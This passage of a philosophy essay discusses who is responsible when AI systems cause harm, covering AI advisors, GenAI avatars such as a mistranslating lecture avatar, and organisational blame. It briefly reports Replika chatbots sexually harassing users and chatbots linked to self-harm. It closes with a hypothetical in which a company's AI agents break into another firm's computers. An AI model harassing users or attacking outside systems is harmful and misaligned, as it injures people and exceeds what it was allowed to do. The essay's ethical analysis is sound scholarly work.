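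They recommend ethical counselling throughout a project and training with thought experiments, scenarios and stories adapted to the technology in question. They have little faith in codes of ethics, citing research suggesting that such codes make no difference to software developers' decisions. But their case for training rests more on argument than on testing, and training could also fail to change decisions. They add that employers matter too, because it is nearly impossible to develop virtues in an immoral environment.

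Practical wisdom was too demanding as a condition for blame, but it makes better sense here, as a standard for doing a job well. It also affects blame indirectly, because professionals have less excuse for ignorance about things their profession expects them to consider. A designer trained to ask who will use a product, for example, can't easily claim later that children never came to mind.

Even so, the co-authors admit that nobody can guarantee a learning system's decisions, however virtuous its developers are. This is the problem Matthias raised. Good designers will cause fewer harms through carelessness, but some unforeseeable harms will remain.

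### Too little responsibility or too much

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a wrong | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | The doctor who can't explain the diagnosis |
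| Public accountability | An official explanation that citizens can examine | A welfare agency relying on a private firm's software |
| Active responsibility | People aware of their duties, and able and willing to carry them out | A manager who sees only the benefits of a product |

The 2022 paper is about the culpability gap, while the training proposed in 2021 addresses the active responsibility gap. Separating the gaps also gives a better reason to dislike AI advisors that give verdicts. Adam may be entirely responsible for his decision, yet if a relative asks why he let Zack die, he may only be able to say that the app recommended it. This case has a gap in moral accountability but no culpability gap. Adam would have had an answer if the advisor had made him work through the decision.

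Some philosophers think that a culpability gap needn't matter. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people are still working this out for AI.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI harms leave too many people responsible rather than too few. He means that they are answerable, or owe others an explanation of their conduct, not that they are to blame. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck meets both conditions. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous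 to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with them. The parents are entitled to hear what happened and that the driver took care.

Kiener extends this to a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software and tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and testers, regulators and safety consultants may be too. Kiener uses Zimmerman's line about the pie to explain how many people can be responsible at once without reducing one another's share, whereas Constantinescu and her co-authors use it to explain how one user's responsibility can grow.

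Kiener thinks that holding all these people to account is impractical, and that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. One remedy is for a suitable person to voluntarily take responsibility, so that others can fairly hold that person answerable.

This doesn't refute Matthias, since Carol and Dan can both owe an explanation without either being to blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it isn't clear why anyone would still need to find someone to blame, unless the answers revealed a fault. That may be enough for the parents of the child the lorry driver killed, but it is less convincing in the case of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, whose deaths were no accident.

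## Blame when people hand over control: avatars and organisations

A GenAI avatar is a digital or robotic figure that represents a real person, who shares control of it with a generative AI system. Unlike an AI advisor, which leaves the final action to its user, the avatar can take that action itself. Constantinescu argued in 2025 that when such an avatar causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

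People and software can share control in several ways. In one customer service design, the software does most of the explaining and listening, so one operator can look after three or more customers at once. After a robotics competition in which most teams had trouble with a screw, one finalist proposed that the operator steer the robot towards an object and let the robot line up its hand.

### Voting by proxy

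Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, begins with a case in which Bill can't attend a council meeting and sends John to vote for him. John's vote counts as Bill's, and Bill is responsible for its consequences. If John picks a fight at the meeting, Bill isn't responsible for that, because the arrangement covered only the vote. John is Bill's proxy because he both represents Bill and acts in his place. Sweeney thinks advanced avatars could be proxies in the same sense.

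Difficulties start when the proxy faces a situation its instructions don't cover. Suppose Bill has told John whom to vote for, and just before the vote the candidate turns out to be a fraud. John can use common sense or ask Bill's friends what he would want. An avatar would have to predict Bill's choice from data about his past behaviour, and nobody could be sure it would decide as Bill would. Sweeney calls this an epistemic gap. Telling the avatar to do nothing when in doubt wouldn't help much, since doubtful cases are common and doing nothing can also cause harm.

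Constantinescu presents the epistemic gap as another kind of responsibility gap, but Sweeney's worry is nearly the opposite. For Sweeney, Bill remains responsible for whatever his proxy does within the arrangement, so he may have to answer for acts he would never have performed. An employer could encourage staff to use avatars so that an employee can always be blamed.

Sweeney appeals to how people already treat proxies, and to the legal rule that employers are liable for what their employees do. These are good reasons to make Bill compensate people, or to expect an explanation from him, which Kiener calls being answerable. They don't show that Bill deserves blame for a choice he neither made nor could have predicted. He would deserve blame only if he met the control and epistemic conditions, and Constantinescu argues that avatar owners often don't.

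### Giving up control to gain it

Constantinescu starts from an idea in Ezio Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020), that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". Di Nucci finds this pattern in both politics and technology. In Constantinescu's version, the proxy-control paradox, an avatar's owner gains control over the outcome by giving up control over the process. A lecturer who speaks no Russian can reach a Russian audience through an avatar that translates live, but only by letting the software choose the words. In older virtual worlds such as Second Life, users controlled their avatars directly, so apart from occasional glitches, an avatar's actions were clearly its user's.

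Someone who delegates a task to a reliable assistant can stay in control without directing every step, and Di Nucci counts this as successful delegation. Constantinescu doubts that owners of GenAI avatars have this kind of control. The lecturer can't choose how the software will translate her words into Russian as she speaks, so she doesn't fully meet the control condition. The software also takes in the surroundings and reacts before the avatar's owner can intervene, which makes the owner "a passive witness" and undermines the epistemic condition. In an emergency rescue, that speed may be the whole reason for using an avatar. Constantinescu calls the resulting responsibility gap a proxy gap.

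The point about speed supports the epistemic half of the argument better than Sweeney's example does. The epistemic condition concerns what Bill knows, and an avatar might predict his wishes perfectly while he had no idea what it was doing.

Constantinescu compares avatar owners to airline pilots, who hand most of the control to an autopilot in poor visibility. After a crash, investigators find out whether the pilots missed a warning or the autopilot failed before anyone assigns blame. With an avatar, people may skip the investigation and blame the owner, because the avatar represents its owner so directly. Owners may even blame themselves. In an experiment that Constantinescu cites, participants felt guilty and wanted to apologise after a robot verbally abused someone in their voice, without any input from them.

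All this shows only that the owner may have an excuse. Someone else may still be to blame, such as a developer who knew about a fault. Constantinescu accepts this and says that a proxy gap is genuine only where no agent meets the conditions, but doesn't work out when developers or organisations are to blame.

### Elena's lecture

Constantinescu sets out four conditions that together make it fair to blame the owner.

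| Condition | Constantinescu's wording | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "understanding the limits and potential of the GenAI avatar" | Epistemic condition |
| Personalisation | "personalization of training data sets to correspond to user identity and preferences" | Epistemic condition |
| Veto | "having the possibility to veto the outcome of GenAI avatars" | Control condition |
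| Outcome | "achieving more outcome control than the user would have achieved" without the AI | Control condition |

Suppose Elena, a historian who speaks no Russian, lectures through an avatar that speaks Russian in her voice. She affectionately greets two scholars in the front row as her old adversaries. The avatar translates "adversaries" as *protivniki*, and they hear an insult. Constantinescu retells how a human interpreter avoided this word when Ronald Reagan, welcoming Mikhail Gorbachev to the White House in 1987, said they were meeting as adversaries. The American interpreter used the Russian for "competitors" instead, because *protivniki* has overtones close to "disgusting".

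Elena meets the understanding condition only if she knows that software will often take over her words and she agrees to it. Constantinescu compares this requirement to informed consent in bioethics and admits that it has a similar weakness, because it is hard to tell Elena enough about everything the avatar might do.

The personalisation condition requires the software to have learned from Elena's own data. Any extra data must fit her values and come from exemplary behaviour in similar settings. She must also have had a real choice of system, so if her university gave her a generic translator and no alternative, Constantinescu wouldn't blame her for the insult. But personalisation only makes the avatar's words more like Elena's; it doesn't help her know what the avatar is saying. Someone who freely chose a crude generic translator for a delicate meeting might be more to blame for the result.

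Elena must also be able to stop the avatar when she disagrees with it. She can't tell when to do so if she doesn't understand the Russian it speaks, so Constantinescu asks for constant feedback between system and owner. The avatar might show Elena an English version of each sentence before speaking it. She wouldn't have to approve every word, but she would need to decide, at the start and at certain later points, how much to delegate. The faster an avatar has to act, the harder this becomes. Constantinescu imagines future avatars that dodge a bullet too quickly for their owners to veto the move.

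The outcome condition is ambiguous because it could apply to the whole lecture or to each sentence in it. The avatar gives Elena more control over the lecture as a whole, because she couldn't give it in Russian otherwise, but she has almost no control over the sentence that offended people. If the condition applied to each sentence, owners would escape blame for nearly every result they didn't want, so it makes more sense to apply it to the whole lecture. But this raises the same problem as Matthias's elevators, which performed well on average although nobody had control over the one bad wait. Constantinescu partly addresses this by excusing owners when the system malfunctions or when its supplier kept quiet about the risks.

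Nothing malfunctioned in Elena's case, since *protivniki* is a correct translation. Constantinescu notes that an avatar can work as designed and still miss a nuance, but doesn't say who is to blame when that happens. The four conditions aren't enough to decide this, because Elena could meet all of them and still have had no way of knowing that the word would offend. Meeting them makes her a candidate for blame, but the usual epistemic condition still applies to the particular harm. If she ignored a warning from the avatar about the word, she is to blame. If there was no warning, and neither she nor the supplier was careless, nobody is to blame.

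### How much autonomy to allow

Like Matthias, Constantinescu argues that the machine can't bear blame and that the human lacks the control and knowledge blame requires. But Matthias treats the loss of control as something that comes with using learning machines, while Constantinescu describes arrangements that would give owners enough control to be responsible again.

These arrangements explain the preference for semi-autonomous avatars. Proxy gaps already arise when a human is partly in control, and a fully autonomous avatar gives its owner no chance to use a veto. Constantinescu therefore wants regulators to encourage avatars with less autonomy. She also wants organisations that deploy them to say how they would answer for what the avatars do.

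Sparrow rejected autonomous weapons altogether. A milder policy is reasonable for avatars, because most of their mistakes will be far less serious than killing surrendering soldiers. But with some avatars, events can move too fast for human supervision, as Sparrow expected in combat. Although Elena can pause her lecture to check a sentence, a rescuer working through a robot in a burning building often can't pause, so keeping the rescuer partly in control doesn't guarantee that there will be someone to blame.

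### Philosophers who deny the gap

Some philosophers think there are no responsibility gaps for such arrangements to close. Constantinescu cites Daniel Tigard's view that once we clarify the concepts, we find no gap. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So if blame is fitting, somebody can be blamed, and there is no gap.

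The argument depends on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition, and they acknowledge that other useful definitions exist. If a harm only *seems* to call for blame, it is not contradictory to find that nobody meets the conditions for blame. Constantinescu mentions the sceptics but doesn't answer them in detail, and instead distinguishes several kinds of gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. One reason is that people compare machines with the wrong humans, as Sparrow did with the human pilot. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, whom nobody would blame. This explanation fits avatars especially well. Nobody meant the insult, but Elena's audience heard it in her voice, so it is natural to feel that someone must have meant it.

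They think the real problem is that some machines have less control over their behaviour than they should, and so expose other people to unacceptable danger. The people who design, build and regulate these machines have a duty to prevent this by giving operators a proper way to intervene, adding safety barriers or restricting where the machines are used. If they neglect this duty, they are to blame for the neglect and indirectly for any harm that results. Harm that occurs even though everyone took proper care is an accident.

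In practice, this is close to Constantinescu's position, since a veto is one way for an operator to intervene. They differ mainly over harms that occur despite everyone taking proper care. Constantinescu would call some of these genuine responsibility voids, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call them accidents. "Accident" seems the better word for Elena's insult, though the word is harder to accept when a machine has deliberately selected its victims.

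### Blame for choosing to delegate

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks illustrate indirect blame with a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely but could have avoided getting drunk. Aristotle says much the same about the drunk man's ignorance. An avatar's owner might similarly be to blame for giving up control.

Constantinescu accepts this for pilots, who may be responsible for switching on an autopilot they know makes mistakes in the conditions they face. The same reasoning should apply to Elena. If the supplier had warned her that the avatar handled jokes badly and she opened with a joke anyway, she couldn't excuse herself by pointing out that the software chose the word.

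Delegating isn't wrong in itself, though. Everyone knows that drinking impairs driving, whereas using a translator is usually sensible and often kind to the audience. The owner is to blame only if, when they delegated, they had a free choice and could reasonably have foreseen this sort of harm. An employee whose manager insists on an avatar may not have had a free choice, and the first users of a new system may not have been able to foresee the harm. Blame for delegating therefore makes proxy gaps rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

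It also helps to reconcile the 2025 paper with the 2022 paper, in which Constantinescu and colleagues held people fully responsible for what they do on an AI advisor's advice. The two papers seem consistent, because Adam heard the app's recommendation and had time to reject it before he told the doctors what to do, while Elena learned what her avatar had said only after it had spoken. One system could both advise a person and act for them. Constantinescu mentions avatars that warn their owners of dangers during a negotiation, and an owner who acts on such a warning is in Adam's position until the avatar acts by itself.

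The 2022 reasoning is harder to reconcile with the 2025 paper. The co-authors called the app an instrument in a chain of events that Adam had started, but Elena started her avatar too. If starting the chain were enough, she would be responsible for the insult, and there would be no proxy gap. The 2025 paper therefore needs a stricter view of control, on which someone can start a process without controlling its outcome. This view is more plausible, but it weakens one of the co-authors' reasons for denying that the app caused Zack's death.

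### Many hands

If Elena's university chose the avatar system, some of the blame may lie with people there, and it may be difficult to say which ones. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. In *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*, Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025) argue that the widespread use of large language models makes it worse. They propose an approach for distributing responsibility, inspired by business ethics and named after its three elements: many agents, many levels and many interactions.

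An example from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks shows why levels matter. A machine in a factory fails and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because safety officers and managers were responsible for putting the safety measures in place and overlooked some. Now suppose a clerk sends a customer a false answer drafted by a language model. The clerk had two minutes to check it because a manager had set a quota. The manager had never seen the supplier's warning about errors because the purchasing department had filed it away. Looking at any one of these people alone would miss how the mistake came about.

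In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Llorca Albareda goes further and argues that the AI responsibility gap is just the problem of many hands and collective agency. Constantinescu's proxy gap doesn't fit this claim neatly, since it starts with one person and one avatar. But deciding whether the proxy gap is genuine also means asking about developers, suppliers and employers, which brings in many hands.

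Constantinescu's earlier work on companies offers another candidate for blame, the company itself. If a company can be blameworthy, it may be to blame even when every employee has an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks warn against inferring that a company is a moral agent just because we want someone to blame. Constantinescu's 2013 argument avoids this mistake because it depends on whether a company's internal practices satisfy Aristotle's conditions.

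In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues make a related argument about companies, discussing people who harmed themselves, or tried to harm others, after talking to chatbots. They draw on Constantinescu's 2022 Aristotelian account, which Voinea co-authored, and hold a company responsible if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it.

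The title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which was followed by reports of suicides among young men. Goethe couldn't control how people read the novel once it was published, but a chatbot company can monitor conversations, notice a dangerous pattern and change the system. Voinea and colleagues cite Replika, which reduced its chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play after noticing that they were sexually harassing users. Companies also choose designs that make chatbots seem like real companions, so they can expect some users to become too attached.

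On this view, a company needn't predict which user will come to harm, or what the chatbot will say, so long as it could foresee that kind of harm. This is a much more sensible standard than Matthias's, which excused a manufacturer because it couldn't predict the particular error. Responsibility gaps are still possible, because Voinea and colleagues accept that some risks are truly unpredictable. But where serious harms keep happening despite precautions, they think a company may have to withdraw the product.

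The same reasoning extends to AI agents that act on their own, though Constantinescu has not applied it to such a case. Suppose a company's agents broke into another firm's computers. On this account, it would make no sense to blame the agents, but people at the company would be to blame if they could reasonably have foreseen that such agents might attack outside systems without better safeguards, and could reasonably have prevented it. They needn't have foreseen the particular target or chosen the attack. If the warning signs were scattered among teams, so that no employee knew enough, we could still blame the company itself on Constantinescu's view, provided its internal practices made it a moral agent.
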